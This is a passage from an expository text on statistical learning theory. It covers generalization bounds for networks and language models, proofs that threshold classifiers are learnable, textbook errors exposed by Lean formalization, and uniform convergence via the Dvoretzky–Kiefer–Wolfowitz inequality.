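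Bagnall and Stewart (2019), in *Certifying the True Error*, proved bounds of this kind in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They trained small networks on 240,000 images to recognise handwritten digits. A network with 2-bit weights, 15,944 bits in total, was right on 92.5 percent of the training images. The finite-class bound guaranteed a true accuracy of at least 77 percent, with a failure probability of one in a billion. A version with 16-bit weights was right on 95.8 percent of the training images, but its 127,104 bits reduced the guarantee to 53 percent. A separate test set of 40,000 images gave higher guarantees, 91 and 94 percent, because a bound from fresh data does not depend on the size of the class.

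A finite class can still be too large for a bound based on the number of hypotheses to be useful. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) makes this point about prompts for language models. A prompt is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so there are finitely many prompts of a given length. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a length of 100, the agnostic theorem requires about 870,000 examples at ε = δ = 0.05.

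For language models, researchers therefore use the weighted Occam bound, which is looser for models with longer descriptions. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first bounds for such models that were better than random guessing. They measured loss as the average number of bits by which a model fails to predict the next token, for which random guessing scores 15.62. An ordinary GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters had a useless bound of 70.76. They then trained a version that could vary in only a small number of directions, so that a short file could describe it, and the bound fell to 12.12.

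This compression made the model much worse. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53, against 4.35 for the ordinary model, and its output was often ungrammatical. The bound on its rate of wrong next-token predictions was 96.41 percent, only slightly below the 99.99 percent error rate of random guessing.

The bounds were weak partly because each document counted as a single example. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens instead. Tokens in a document are not independent, so they replaced Hoeffding's inequality with one for martingales, a type of random sequence in which each term can depend on earlier ones. With 1.2 trillion tokens, they got better-than-random bounds for LLaMA models of up to 70 billion parameters, using public versions with 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At 2 bits, the largest model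 takes about 140 billion bits to describe, and the square root in the bound is about 0.2.

This bound guarantees a weaker kind of generalization. It covers new next tokens drawn after the training contexts, but not new contexts. The researchers argue that it is still informative, because many tokens can plausibly follow a given context.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, improved the formula. They studied models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. The main quantity in their bound is

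C ≈ (parameters per token) × (bits per parameter) × ln 2,

and the largest term is C ln V, where V is the size of the vocabulary. The earlier token-level bound grew with the square root of C, which is larger when C is small. In their worked example, with 3 bits per parameter and 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the true loss exceeds the training loss by at most about 1.8 nats per token. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) The training loss is around 2 nats and random guessing scores about 11, so the guarantee is far from vacuous. When they evaluated the bound on Pythia models with 4 bits per parameter, it improved with model size. The improvement came from smaller terms, because C itself stays the same if the bits per parameter and the tokens per parameter do.

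*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reduces C by describing how to train a model instead of listing its parameters. A "student" model generates candidate training examples from a known random seed. A stronger "teacher" model selects one, the student trains on it, and this repeats. Anyone who has the seed and the list of selections can rebuild the student exactly, without the teacher. Each selection takes few bits to record if the two models make similar predictions, however many parameters they have.

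For compute-optimal language models, the description takes about 1 bit per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, this would lower C ln V from about 1.5 nats at 4 bits to under 0.4. For models of up to billions of parameters, the resulting bounds are tighter than those from an idealized 4-bit rounding that loses no accuracy. They also tighten as models grow, because larger models need fewer bits per parameter. Producing the file would take impractically long, but the bound only requires that the code exists and that its length is known.

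The bound holds for the student but not for the teacher. Bounds for rounded networks have the same limitation, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) warns that they may not hold for the original models. A bound for the original model must also account for the loss introduced by replacing it. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) uses a finite class built from a pool of concepts and adds terms for this loss.

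*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) gives a general method for bounding a classifier's true error by comparing it with a simpler replacement. If the original classifier is wrong about an example, then either the replacement is also wrong or the two disagree. The original's true error is therefore at most the replacement's true error plus the probability of disagreement. That probability does not depend on the true labels, so one can estimate it from unlabelled examples that played no part in training. The paper applies the method to image classifiers and to language models that classify product reviews, without changing the original models. For a threshold, the probability of disagreement is the probability that an example falls between the original cut-off and the rounded one. In the two-point example it is 1/2, and one could detect this with a modest number of unlabelled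 patients, whatever the number of bits.

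## A direct proof that thresholds are learnable

The bad events of different thresholds overlap so much that a single event contains the bad events of all thresholds below the true one. Bounding the probability of that event gives a proof that doesn't require counting hypotheses or rounding.

### The largest positive level

Protein levels are never negative, so let the instances be the numbers from 0 upwards and the true cut-off t be at least 0. Tassarotti and colleagues analyse a learner that returns t̂, the largest sampled level with label 1, or 0 if no sampled level has label 1.

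Every ill patient has a level of at most t, so t̂ ≤ t. The learner's rule is wrong only on levels in (t̂, t], where it labels ill patients 0 instead of 1. Its true error is D((t̂, t]), the probability of that interval. No sampled level lies in the interval, because a sampled patient there would be ill and have a level higher than t̂.

If D((0, t]) ≤ ε, the error is at most ε for every sample, because the interval (t̂, t] lies inside (0, t].

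Now suppose D((0, t]) > ε. The proof uses a point θ between 0 and t with two properties:

D([θ, t]) ≥ ε and D((θ, t]) ≤ ε.

If levels are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and t = 5, then θ = 4.5 works at ε = 0.05, because both intervals have probability 0.05. The intervals differ only in whether they include θ, which affects their probabilities only if θ is an atom (a single point with positive probability). We prove below that a suitable θ exists for every distribution.

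A cut-off s below t is bad if D((s, t]) > ε. Since D((θ, t]) ≤ ε, every bad s below t is smaller than θ, so (s, t] contains [θ, t]. If h_s fits the sample, no sampled level lies in (s, t], and hence none lies in [θ, t]. The event that no sampled level lies in [θ, t] therefore occurs whenever any bad cut-off below t fits the sample, even though there are uncountably many such cut-offs.

One patient's level falls outside [θ, t] with probability at most 1 − ε. The m levels are independent, so they all fall outside with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. The learner's output fits the sample and is at most t, which gives

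Pr(L_D(h_t̂) > ε) ≤ (1 − ε)^m.

The right-hand side is at most δ when

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

At ε = δ = 0.05 this is 58.4, so 59 patients are enough. Lowering ε to 0.01 raises the number to 299.

The finite-class proof gave the bound |H|(1 − ε)^m. The bound here is just (1 − ε)^m, even though the class is uncountable. The finite-class theorem required 153 patients when the scientist allowed 101 cut-offs, and 948 when she stored cut-offs in 64 bits.

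On a grid, it was enough to consider the bad cut-off nearest to t, but among the real numbers there may be no nearest one. For example, if the levels are evenly spread and t = 5, the bad cut-offs below t might be all the numbers below 4.5, a set with no largest member. The proof therefore uses the set's upper edge, θ, which is 4.5 here and is not a bad cut-off.

A sharper analysis of this learner cannot lower the figure of 59. With evenly spread levels and t = 5, the error exceeds 0.05 exactly when t̂ is below 4.5, meaning that no sampled level lies between 4.5 and 5. The probability of this is 0.95^m, which is 0.0485 for 59 patients and 0.0510 for 58, so 58 are too few.

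The typical error is much smaller than the guaranteed one. The bound holds for every ε at once, so we can integrate it to bound the average error:

∫₀¹ (1 − u)^m du = 1/(m + 1).

With 59 patients the average is at most 1.7 percent, and at least half of all samples give an error below 1.2 percent.

This proof assumes that every label is correct. If the laboratory wrongly records one healthy patient with a level of 9 as ill, the learner returns a cut-off of at least 9, however many other patients are in the sample. Learning from noisy labels requires a different learner and a different proof.

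### Any consistent learner

Let b₀ be the largest sampled level with label 1 and b₁ the smallest with label 0. A consistent learner may return any cut-off c with b₀ ≤ c < b₁, and c can now be above t. In that case the rule gives false alarms on (t, c].

The proof needs a second interval for these errors. If the levels above t have total probability at most ε, no cut-off above t is bad. Otherwise, let u be the smallest number above t for which D((t, u]) ≥ ε. The open interval (t, u) then has probability at most ε, so every bad cut-off above t is at least u. If such a bad cut-off fits the sample, no sampled level lies in (t, u].

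A consistent learner can therefore fail only if the sample misses [θ, t] or misses (t, u]. The union bound over these two events gives

Pr(L_D(h_c) > ε) ≤ 2(1 − ε)^m,

and m ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − ε) examples are enough. At the running values this is 71.9, so 72 patients suffice. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David and Wortman Vaughan both prove the two-sided result with the slightly larger bound 2e^(−εm), which leads to m ≥ ln(2/δ)/ε and accounts for the figure of 74 in earlier sections.

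The two-sided bound also applies when cut-offs can be anywhere on the real line. If nobody in the sample is ill, there is no lowest cut-off to return, but any cut-off below all the sampled levels is consistent, so the guarantee for a sample of 72 still holds.

If the guarantee has to cover every consistent learner, the requirement of 72 patients cannot be lowered either. With evenly spread levels and t = 5, the probability that some consistent cut-off is bad is 2(0.95)^m − 0.9^m. The union bound counts the probability that the sample misses both intervals twice, so the formula subtracts it once. For 71 patients the probability of a bad consistent cut-off is 0.052, which is above 0.05.

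Some consistent learners can do better on some distributions. When levels are evenly spread, the errors of Wortman Vaughan's midpoint learner on the two sides partly cancel. In the same example it fails with probability very close to 0.9^m, and 29 patients are enough. But this advantage depends on the units of measurement. Suppose the healthy levels are spread over many orders of magnitude above t, with equal probability for each factor of ten, while all ill levels lie just below t. There is then little probability between the midpoint and the lowest healthy level in the sample, so the midpoint's error is almost the whole probability between t and that level. The failure probability returns to nearly 0.95^m.

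Each of the two intervals can have probability ε, instead of ε/2, because a threshold errs on only one side of t at a time. Blumer and colleagues learn the "medium build" rectangle by returning the smallest rectangle that contains all positive examples. Unlike a threshold, this rectangle can be wrong on all four sides at once, because it can be too small on each of them. They therefore give each side a strip of probability at least ε/4 and apply the union bound to four events. Their sample size is (4/ε) ln(4/δ), or 351 at the running values. In n dimensions it is (2n/ε) ln(2n/δ), so the sample size depends on the number of unknown sides, even though each side can lie at any real number.

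### When no interval has probability exactly ε

Many presentations of this proof choose θ so that [θ, t] has probability exactly ε, but such a θ need not exist. The proof needs the probability to be at least ε so that a large sample will probably contain a point in the interval, and at most ε so that errors confined to the interval are acceptable.

Tassarotti and colleagues give a counterexample in which the level is 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2, the true cut-off is 0.5, and ε = 0.25. As a decreases from 0.5, the probability of the interval [a, 0.5] stays at 0 until a reaches 0, where it jumps to 1/2, so it never equals 0.25.

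Their repair is to define

θ = sup{d : D([d, t]) ≥ ε},

the supremum, or least upper bound, of the points d for which [d, t] has probability at least ε. In the case that needs θ, D((0, t]) > ε, so 0 belongs to this set. No member of the set exceeds t, so the supremum exists. For the coin flip it is 0. The closed interval [0, 0.5] has probability 1/2, which is at least 0.25, and the half-open interval (0, 0.5] has probability 0, which is at most 0.25.

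To prove the first inequality in general, we choose points x_1 ≤ x_2 ≤ … in the set that converge to θ. The intervals [x_n, t] each have probability at least ε, and their intersection is [θ, t]. By countable additivity, the probabilities of a shrinking sequence of sets converge to the probability of their intersection, so D([θ, t]) ≥ ε.

The second inequality is immediate if θ = t, because (θ, t] is then empty. Otherwise, let y_1 > y_2 > … be points strictly between θ and t that converge to θ. Each y_n is greater than θ, the supremum of the set, so y_n is not in the set and [y_n, t] has probability less than ε. These intervals grow, and their union is (θ, t], so D((θ, t]) is the limit of their probabilities and is at most ε.

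The sample must contain a point in [θ, t], which includes any atom at θ. If it does, t̂ is at least θ, so the learner's rule labels θ correctly, and errors can occur only in (θ, t].

The theorem is true for distributions with atoms, and atoms can make the task easier. If the two levels of the coin flip are moved to 1 and 2, with a true cut-off of 1.5, the learner makes no errors once the sample contains an ill patient, so it fails with probability (1/2)^m. Five patients are enough at δ = 0.05, for any ε.

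Tassarotti and colleagues found the mistake in two standard textbooks. In *An Introduction to Computational Learning Theory* (1994), Kearns and Vazirani slide the side of a rectangle until the strip "encloses exactly" the required probability. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David do the same in an exercise on rectangles. Van Erven (2021) also notes, in *Errata Relevant to Machine Learning Theory Course for 'Understanding Machine Learning'*, that the probability in that exercise cannot be exact when the distribution has atoms. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's lemma on thresholds uses the same step, placing an interval of probability exactly ε on each side of the true cut-off.

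Blumer and colleagues had already defined the strips correctly in 1989, as the smallest ones with probability at least ε/4. Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar also define them correctly in their textbook, and they note Kearns and Vazirani's mistake in the errata to its first printing. Neither work proves that the strips have the required properties, which Mohri and colleagues call "not hard to see". Tassarotti and colleagues warn against exaggerating the errors, because the proofs can be repaired and each book later derives the result correctly from a general theorem.

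For the proof to work, the intervals need the right endpoints as well as probability at least ε. Wortman Vaughan labels points at or above the cut-off 1 and takes two intervals of probability at least ε, both of which include the true cut-off. Suppose 90 percent of instances are at the true cut-off of 0.9 and the rest are at 0.6. At ε = 0.05, both intervals shrink to the point 0.9. A sample that contains only 0.9 hits both intervals but gives the learner no negative example. The learner then returns 0.45, halfway between 0.9 and its default of 0, and mislabels 10 percent of instances. The stated sample size is still correct, and leaving the true cut-off out of the lower interval fixes this step of the proof.

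### A proof by percentiles

We can also avoid θ. Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues (2020) recall in *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* that applying a suitable function to a uniform random number between 0 and 1 can produce any distribution on the real line. For the blood test, we can think of this number as the patient's percentile, written as a fraction. If many patients share a level, we spread their percentiles evenly over the range that level occupies.

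Let F(x) again be the probability of a level of at most x. A patient is ill exactly when their percentile is at most F(t). Let û be the largest percentile among the ill patients in the sample, or 0 if there are none. Everyone with a percentile of up to û has a level of at most t̂, so F(t̂) ≥ û. The learner's true error therefore satisfies

F(t) − F(t̂) ≤ F(t) − û.

If the error is above ε, no sampled percentile lies between F(t) − ε and F(t). Percentiles are uniform, so all m samples miss this interval with probability (1 − ε)^m.

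The right-hand side of the inequality is the error the same learner would make on evenly spread percentiles with a cut-off of F(t). Evenly spread levels are therefore the worst case for this learner, and atoms can only reduce its error. The argument relies on the order of the real line, because a higher percentile must never correspond to a lower level.

### The proof in Lean

Tassarotti and colleagues checked the one-sided proof in Lean, a proof-checking program similar to Coq. The argument takes about a page on paper. They divided the formal version into four parts so that technical details would not obscure the ideas of the paper proof.

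The formal statement has to treat the training sample and the fresh patient as separate draws from the same distribution. Training is a short random program that draws the levels, labels them, replaces each healthy level by 0 and returns the maximum. The Giry monad, a construction that chains random steps together, turns this program into a probability distribution over cut-offs. The theorem is that this distribution gives probability at least 1 − δ to the cut-offs with error at most ε. It covers every distribution of levels, so a proof that assumed there were no atoms would not be enough.

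Another part contains two facts about the learner that hold for every sample. Its output is never above the true cut-off and never below a positive example. Both proofs are trivial. The theorem would hold for any learner with these two properties, but in this setting only one learner has them for every true cut-off. The output cannot be higher than the largest positive level in the sample, because that level might itself be the true cut-off. If there are no positive examples, the output must be 0, because the true cut-off might be 0. Other consistent learners, such as the midpoint rule, need the two-sided proof.

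A third part, about a quarter of the code, proves that the sets and functions involved are measurable. The remaining part bounds the probabilities. It includes the step the authors found hardest in the whole project, proving that a θ satisfying the two inequalities exists, which the textbooks get wrong or leave to the reader. Tristan and colleagues verified the same theorem by representing programs as functions of uniform random numbers, and they also report that formalizing it exposed errors and omissions in several published accounts. Lean's mathematical library had measure theory but no probability theory at the time, so they wrote about 2,500 lines to add it.

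The sample size in Tassarotti and colleagues' theorem looks smaller by one than the bound derived above. Their Lean code requires n > ln δ / ln(1 − ε) − 1, but a vector with index n in that code holds n + 1 examples. In terms of the number of examples, m = n + 1, the condition is m > ln δ / ln(1 − ε), which matches the bound above. The article's text keeps the "−1" but calls n the number of examples. At the running values, that version would allow 58 patients, and with evenly spread levels, learning from 58 patients fails with probability 0.051, slightly above δ. The machine-checked theorem is correct. The error is in translating it into ordinary notation, which Lean does not check.

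Existing formal proofs for finite classes do not cover thresholds. Martin Zinkevich published a Lean library in 2020 with theorems on the PAC learnability of finite classes, and Bagnall and Stewart's Coq proof is also limited to finite classes. The Coq proof is further restricted to discrete distributions and assumes two inequalities from probability theory as axioms. The general theory of VC dimension does cover thresholds, but Tassarotti and colleagues judged its formalization to be beyond the scope of their project and left it as a next step.

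### Later machine-checked bounds

Researchers have since formalized much more general results. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* bounds the largest gap between sample averages and true averages over a class of functions. The bound uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well functions in the class can match randomly chosen signs. The basic theorem covers countable classes, and an extension covers many uncountable ones by approximating them with a countable subset. The extension requires that, at each fixed point, the function's value vary continuously with the parameter. Thresholds do not meet this condition under the usual distance between cut-offs, because h_t(x) jumps from 0 to 1 when t reaches x.

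Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, went further with about 30,000 lines of Lean. They consider the Rademacher result too loose for many purposes because it controls the whole class at once. Controlling only the functions close to the best one gives sharper bounds but requires stronger tools from probability theory. The formalization includes Dudley's entropy integral, which bounds the fluctuations of a class by counting the small balls needed to cover it at every scale. It also applies the theory to least-squares regression. The researchers planned the proofs and divided them into lemmas, and an AI agent, Claude Code, wrote the formal details. The project took about 500 hours of supervised work.

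Gupta has formalized the measurability step in the proof that finite VC dimension implies learnability. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026), which studies problems with more than two labels, includes Lean proofs of its main new upper and lower bounds. The lower-bound proof assumes one combinatorial lemma, which Lean has verified only in the smallest case.

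## Noisy labels: uniform convergence for thresholds

The interval proof relies on a true cut-off that labels everyone correctly. Suppose instead that levels are spread evenly between 0 and 10, that patients at or below 5 are ill with probability 0.9, and that patients above 5 are ill with probability 0.1. The true error of h_t is then 0.1 + 0.08|t − 5|. Even the best cut-off, 5, misdiagnoses 10 percent of patients.

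### Why the interval proof fails

The cut-off 5 fits a sample of 100 patients with probability 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, and no other cut-off is more likely to fit, so a consistent learner usually has no cut-off to return. The learner that returns the largest level with label 1 gets worse with more data, because some ill patients have levels close to 10. Its cut-off approaches 10 as the sample grows, and its error approaches 0.5.

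ERM can still find a threshold with the fewest mistakes by comparing at most m + 1 cut-offs, because the number of mistakes changes only when the cut-off passes a sampled level. But a bad threshold no longer has to fit the whole sample for ERM to choose it. It only has to make fewer mistakes than the good ones. The thresholds h_5 and h_6 disagree only on levels above 5 and up to 6, so h_6 makes fewer mistakes exactly when the sample contains more ill than healthy patients in that range.

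Unlike the bad events with perfect labels, events of this kind are not nested. Suppose the sample has two healthy patients and one ill patient between 5 and 5.7, and two ill patients between 5.7 and 6. Then h_6 makes fewer mistakes than h_5, but h_5.7 makes more. The proof therefore has to control the counts of patients in many intervals at once, rather than in just one.

### Sample errors that are close for every threshold

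For one threshold fixed in advance, the sample error converges to the true error by the law of large numbers. Hoeffding's inequality gives a rate, by which 738 patients are enough to bring the two within 0.05 of each other with probability 0.95. Boero, Hounie and colleagues explain in *Everywhere Learning* (2026) that this is not enough for ERM, which may choose a hypothesis for which the sample is misleading.

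Uniform convergence rules this out. A class H has this property if there is a function m(ε, δ) such that, for every distribution D, a sample of at least m(ε, δ) examples satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|L_S(h) − L_D(h)| ≤ ε for all h in H.

The phrase "for all h" comes after "with probability at least 1 − δ", so the same sample must give accurate error estimates for every hypothesis. If the order were reversed, each hypothesis could have its own set of samples that give inaccurate estimates, and with uncountably many hypotheses these sets might together contain every sample, as they did for the functions that are 1 at only finitely many points.

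Uniform convergence makes ERM succeed, by the same steps as in the finite-class proof. Let ĥ be the output of ERM, let h′ be any hypothesis in H, and suppose that no sample error is off by more than ε. Then

L_D(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) + ε

 ≤ L_S(h′) + ε

 ≤ L_D(h′) + 2ε.

Since h′ was arbitrary, the error of ĥ is at most 2ε above the infimum over the class. The finite-class proof took h′ to be the best hypothesis, but there may be no best threshold if the distribution has atoms. Using an arbitrary h′ covers that case too.

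### Half-lines and the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem

Suppose for a moment that every patient is healthy. Then h_t errs exactly on the patients with levels of at most t, so its true error is F(t), the distribution function, and its sample error is

F_m(t) = the fraction of sampled levels that are at most t.

This is the empirical distribution function, a step function that rises by 1/m at each sampled level. Uniform convergence for these errors means that the step function is close to F everywhere. Glivenko and Cantelli proved in 1933 that the largest gap between the two tends to 0 with probability 1 as m grows. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the classical example of uniform convergence. The theorem lets a statistician estimate an entire distribution without assuming any particular shape, and some authors call it the fundamental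 theorem of mathematical statistics.

A short proof uses the probability-spaced grid from the discretization argument. A learner could not use this grid because it depends on the unknown distribution, but a proof can because the grid does not depend on the sample. Let q_1, …, q_99 be the percentiles of D, so that q_i is the smallest number with F(q_i) ≥ i/100. At most i/100 of patients have levels strictly below q_i.

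Suppose that at each percentile the sample gives the right share of patients to within 0.04, both for levels at most q_i and for levels strictly below q_i. F and F_m never decrease as t increases. So for any t with q_i ≤ t < q_(i+1), F_m(t) is at most the sampled share strictly below q_(i+1), which is at most (i + 1)/100 + 0.04, and F(t) is at least i/100. F_m(t) is therefore at most 0.05 above F(t), and the same reasoning from the other side shows that it is at most 0.05 below. Below the first percentile and above the last, the limits 0 and 1 replace the missing neighbour.

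Monotonicity reduces the uncountably many cut-offs to 99, one at each percentile, and the argument needs two one-sided estimates at each, or 198 in total. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, the probability that at least one estimate fails is at most 198e^(−0.0032m), which is below 0.05 when m = 2,589 patients. This sample size is enough for every distribution, with or without atoms.

### The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality

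The number 2,589 is more than three times what is needed. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz showed in 1956 that the probability of a gap above ε is at most a constant times e^(−2mε²), without specifying the constant. Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, proved that the constant can be 2:

Pr(|F_m(t) − F(t)| > ε for some t) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²).

Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound for a single t chosen in advance, so covering uncountably many half-lines at once does not weaken the bound. With 738 patients, the scientist can draw a band extending 0.05 above and below the staircase, and the band contains the whole curve F with probability at least 0.95.

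It does add something to the sample that is actually necessary. Hoeffding's bound is loose for a single half-line: by the normal approximation, about 385 patients are enough to estimate the share below the median to within 0.05. For the whole curve, Massart's bound is nearly exact. Dudley (2011), in *The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequality with Sharp Constant*, derives the optimality of the constant 2 from a limit that Kolmogorov found in 1933. For a continuous F and large m, the probability of a gap above u/√m approaches

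2(e^(−2u²) − e^(−8u²) + e^(−18u²) − …).

At a failure probability of 0.05, the second term is below one in a million, so a sample much smaller than 738 would not be enough. Controlling the gap at every cut-off therefore takes about twice as many patients as controlling it at the median alone. The factor is this small because the gaps at neighbouring cut-offs are almost the same random quantity.

A weaker version of the inequality has a proof that fits in two paragraphs. As in the proof by percentiles, replace each patient's level by a percentile between 0 and 1, which is uniformly distributed. Let G_m(u) be the fraction of sampled percentiles that are at most u. The largest gap between F_m and F is at most the largest gap between G_m(u) and u. Now move u upwards from 0. A patient whose percentile is above u is equally likely to be anywhere in the remaining range, so the chance of still being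 above a later point v is (1 − v)/(1 − u). It follows that the ratio (1 − G_m(u))/(1 − u) has an expected future value equal to its present value, which makes it a martingale. So is

M(u) = (G_m(u) − u)/(1 − u),

which is 1 minus that ratio and starts at 0.

Doob's maximal inequality bounds the probability that a martingale ever gets high in terms of its final value. For any λ > 0,

Pr(M(u) ≥ ε for some u ≤ 1/2) ≤ e^(−λε) E[e^(λM(1/2))].

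At u = 1/2, M equals 2G_m(1/2) − 1, which is an average of m independent coin tosses with values 1 and −1, so the expectation is at most e^(λ²/(2m)). Setting λ = mε makes the right-hand side e^(−mε²/2). If the staircase is more than ε too high at some u ≤ 1/2, then M(u) also exceeds ε, because dividing by 1 − u enlarges a positive gap. The same bound holds when the staircase is too low, and for the upper half of the range if we read it from right to left. By the union bound over these four cases, the probability of a gap above ε is at most 4e^(−mε²/2) for any distribution.

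This exponent is a quarter of the right one. Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, obtains the sharp constant with a reverse martingale and Doob's inequality. Massart's one-sided inequality, for a staircase that is too high, gives the bound e^(−2mε²) only when that bound is at most 1/2. Reeve removes this restriction, which makes no difference at δ = 0.05 but can matter when the inequality is a step in another proof. *Confidence envelopes for the false discoveries with heterogeneous data* (2026) considers independent observations with different distributions, as when the scientist's patients come from several hospitals. The staircase then approximates the average of the distribution functions, and the one-sided bound becomes e · e^(−2mε²). The derivation requires the one-sided inequality at every deviation, so Massart's version alone would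 have given a bound twice as large.

These statements all concern the largest gap over uncountably many cut-offs. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out that the largest gap over the rational cut-offs is the same, so the event has a probability in the ordinary sense.

### From half-lines to classification errors

When some patients are ill and others healthy, the error of a threshold consists of false alarms and missed cases:

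L_D(h_t) = Pr(y = 0 and x ≤ t) + Pr(y = 1 and x > t).

As t rises, the first term grows and the second shrinks, so their sum can go up and down. The sum is therefore not a distribution function, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality does not apply to it directly. We can apply the inequality to each term separately by changing the data. For the false alarms, we keep the levels of healthy patients and move every ill patient to +∞. The share of patients at or below t is then exactly the false-alarm rate of h_t. For the missed cases, we keep the levels of ill patients and move every healthy patient to −∞, so the share above t is the rate of missed cases. Infinite levels are allowed because the inequality depends only on the order of the levels, and we could first map the whole line into a bounded interval while preserving that order.

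If both rates are within ε/2 of their true values for every t, every sample error is within ε of the true error. Each condition fails with probability at most 2e^(−2m(ε/2)²), so

Pr(|L_S(h_t) − L_D(h_t)| > ε for some t) ≤ 4e^(−mε²/2),

and a sample of size

m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(4/δ)

is enough. For a deviation of 0.05 this is 3,506 patients, against 738 for one fixed threshold.

Most of the increase comes from splitting ε in two, but some of it is unavoidable. Suppose each label is the toss of a fair coin, independent of the level, so every threshold has a true error of 1/2. As the cut-off moves up past each sampled patient, the number of mistakes rises or falls by one at random. With 738 patients, the probability that this random walk takes some threshold's sample error more than 0.05 away from 1/2 is about 0.11, so Massart's bound of 0.05 on that probability cannot hold for classification errors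 in general. A little over 900 patients would bring the probability down to 0.05 in this example. The bound of 3,506 is probably several times too large, but it has the right form. Alon and colleagues give (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² as the best possible order for classes of VC dimension d, and d = 1 for thresholds.

To guarantee that ERM has an excess error of at most 0.05, the three-line argument requires deviations of at most 0.025, which takes 14,023 patients. The finite-class theorem gave almost the same number, 14,004, for a grid of a million cut-offs, and 38,441 for cut-offs stored in 64 bits. Sutherland's refinement for finite classes helps here too, because the comparison threshold h′ does not depend on the sample. It is enough that false alarms and missed cases are nowhere underestimated by more than ε/3 and that the error of h′ is not overestimated by more than ε/3. The one-sided inequalities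 bound the probability of failure by 3e^(−2mε²/9), and

m ≥ (9/(2ε²)) ln(3/δ)

gives 7,370 patients for the same guarantee.

### A proof that works with errors directly

Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, proves uniform convergence for threshold predictors without splitting the error or citing the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. The thresholds apply to a score between −1 and 1 that a learner computes for each instance. The learner builds the score from half of its sample and chooses the cut-off by ERM on the other half, where it uses the score as it would use a protein level.

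The proof first replaces the unknown true errors by errors on a second, imaginary sample of the same size. Exchanging a pair of examples between the two samples changes nothing in distribution, so the proof can attach a random sign, 1 or −1, to each example. This step, known as symmetrization, bounds the expected largest deviation by

(2/m) E[ largest |Σ σ_i · (mistake of h_t on example i)| over all t ],

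where σ_1, …, σ_m are the random signs and a mistake counts as 1.

If we fix the sample and sort its examples by score, every threshold gives one label to the first k examples and the other label to the rest, for some k between 0 and m. The signed sum is then the sum of a part that does not depend on the cut-off and a partial sum of k random signs. The first part has expected size at most √m. The partial sums form a random walk, so by Doob's inequality the largest of them has expected size at most 2√m. The expected largest deviation is therefore at most 6/√m.

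It remains to pass from the average sample to nearly all samples. Changing one example alters the largest deviation by at most 1/m, and McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to functions with this property, shows that the deviation exceeds its mean by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) with probability at most δ. Zou rounds the total up to

7√(ln(e/δ)/m).

At a deviation of 0.05, this formula requires 78,317 examples, or 20,874 if we keep the unrounded sum, compared with 3,506 from the inequality for distribution functions. Zou's theorem concerns only the order of growth, so the constants do not affect it, but in practice the theory specific to the real line greatly reduces the number of examples needed. Both arguments use the ordering of the examples to turn a search over all cut-offs into a question about the highest point of a random walk.

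### What uniform convergence is needed for

Uniform convergence is sufficient for ERM, but the proof for perfect labels did not use it. That proof required only that no bad threshold have a sample error of zero, and 72 patients were enough for that. With 72 patients, sample errors can still be inaccurate. If levels are spread evenly and the true cut-off is 5, a cut-off of 10 has true error 1/2, but its sample error is off by more than 0.05 in about 40 percent of samples. This inaccuracy is harmless because a sample error of 0.4 or 0.6 rules the threshold out just as well as 0.5 does. A proof through uniform convergence would have required 3,506 patients.

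But noisy labels do make the task harder for every learner. Suppose all patients have a level of exactly 5 and are ill with probability either 0.526 or 0.474. A threshold can only label all of them ill or all of them healthy, and the wrong choice has an excess error of 0.052. Finding the right one with probability 0.95 takes about 1,000 patients, because the learner has to tell two close probabilities apart. The number of patients needed grows in proportion to 1/ε², so no better proof could bring the agnostic sample size down to the realizable one.

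For some tasks, uniform convergence does not guarantee learnability. Boero and colleagues show this for learners that must minimize one loss while keeping another below a limit with probability 1, even when uniform convergence holds for all the losses involved. For example, suppose the scientist wants as few false alarms as possible from a threshold rule that misses no ill patient. Half of the population is healthy with levels between 5 and 9, and almost everyone else is ill with a level below 5, but one patient in a billion is ill with a level of 9. The best permitted rule has a cut-off of 9 and gives false alarms to half of the population. A sample of realistic size will not include the rare patient, so it looks the same as a sample from a population without such patients, where a cut-off of 5 gives no false alarms. Boero and colleagues require the learner to come close to the optimal loss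 in both cases, and no sample size achieves this for every distribution.

Learning can also succeed where ERM is unreliable. Zou's paper covers partial concept classes, whose classifiers may be undefined on some instances. ERM can fail on these classes even when their VC dimension is finite. Zou's learner instead computes a score by averaging predictions from many parts of the sample, and it uses uniform convergence only in the last step, to choose a cut-off for that score.

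## Counting labellings instead of hypotheses: the growth function and VC dimension

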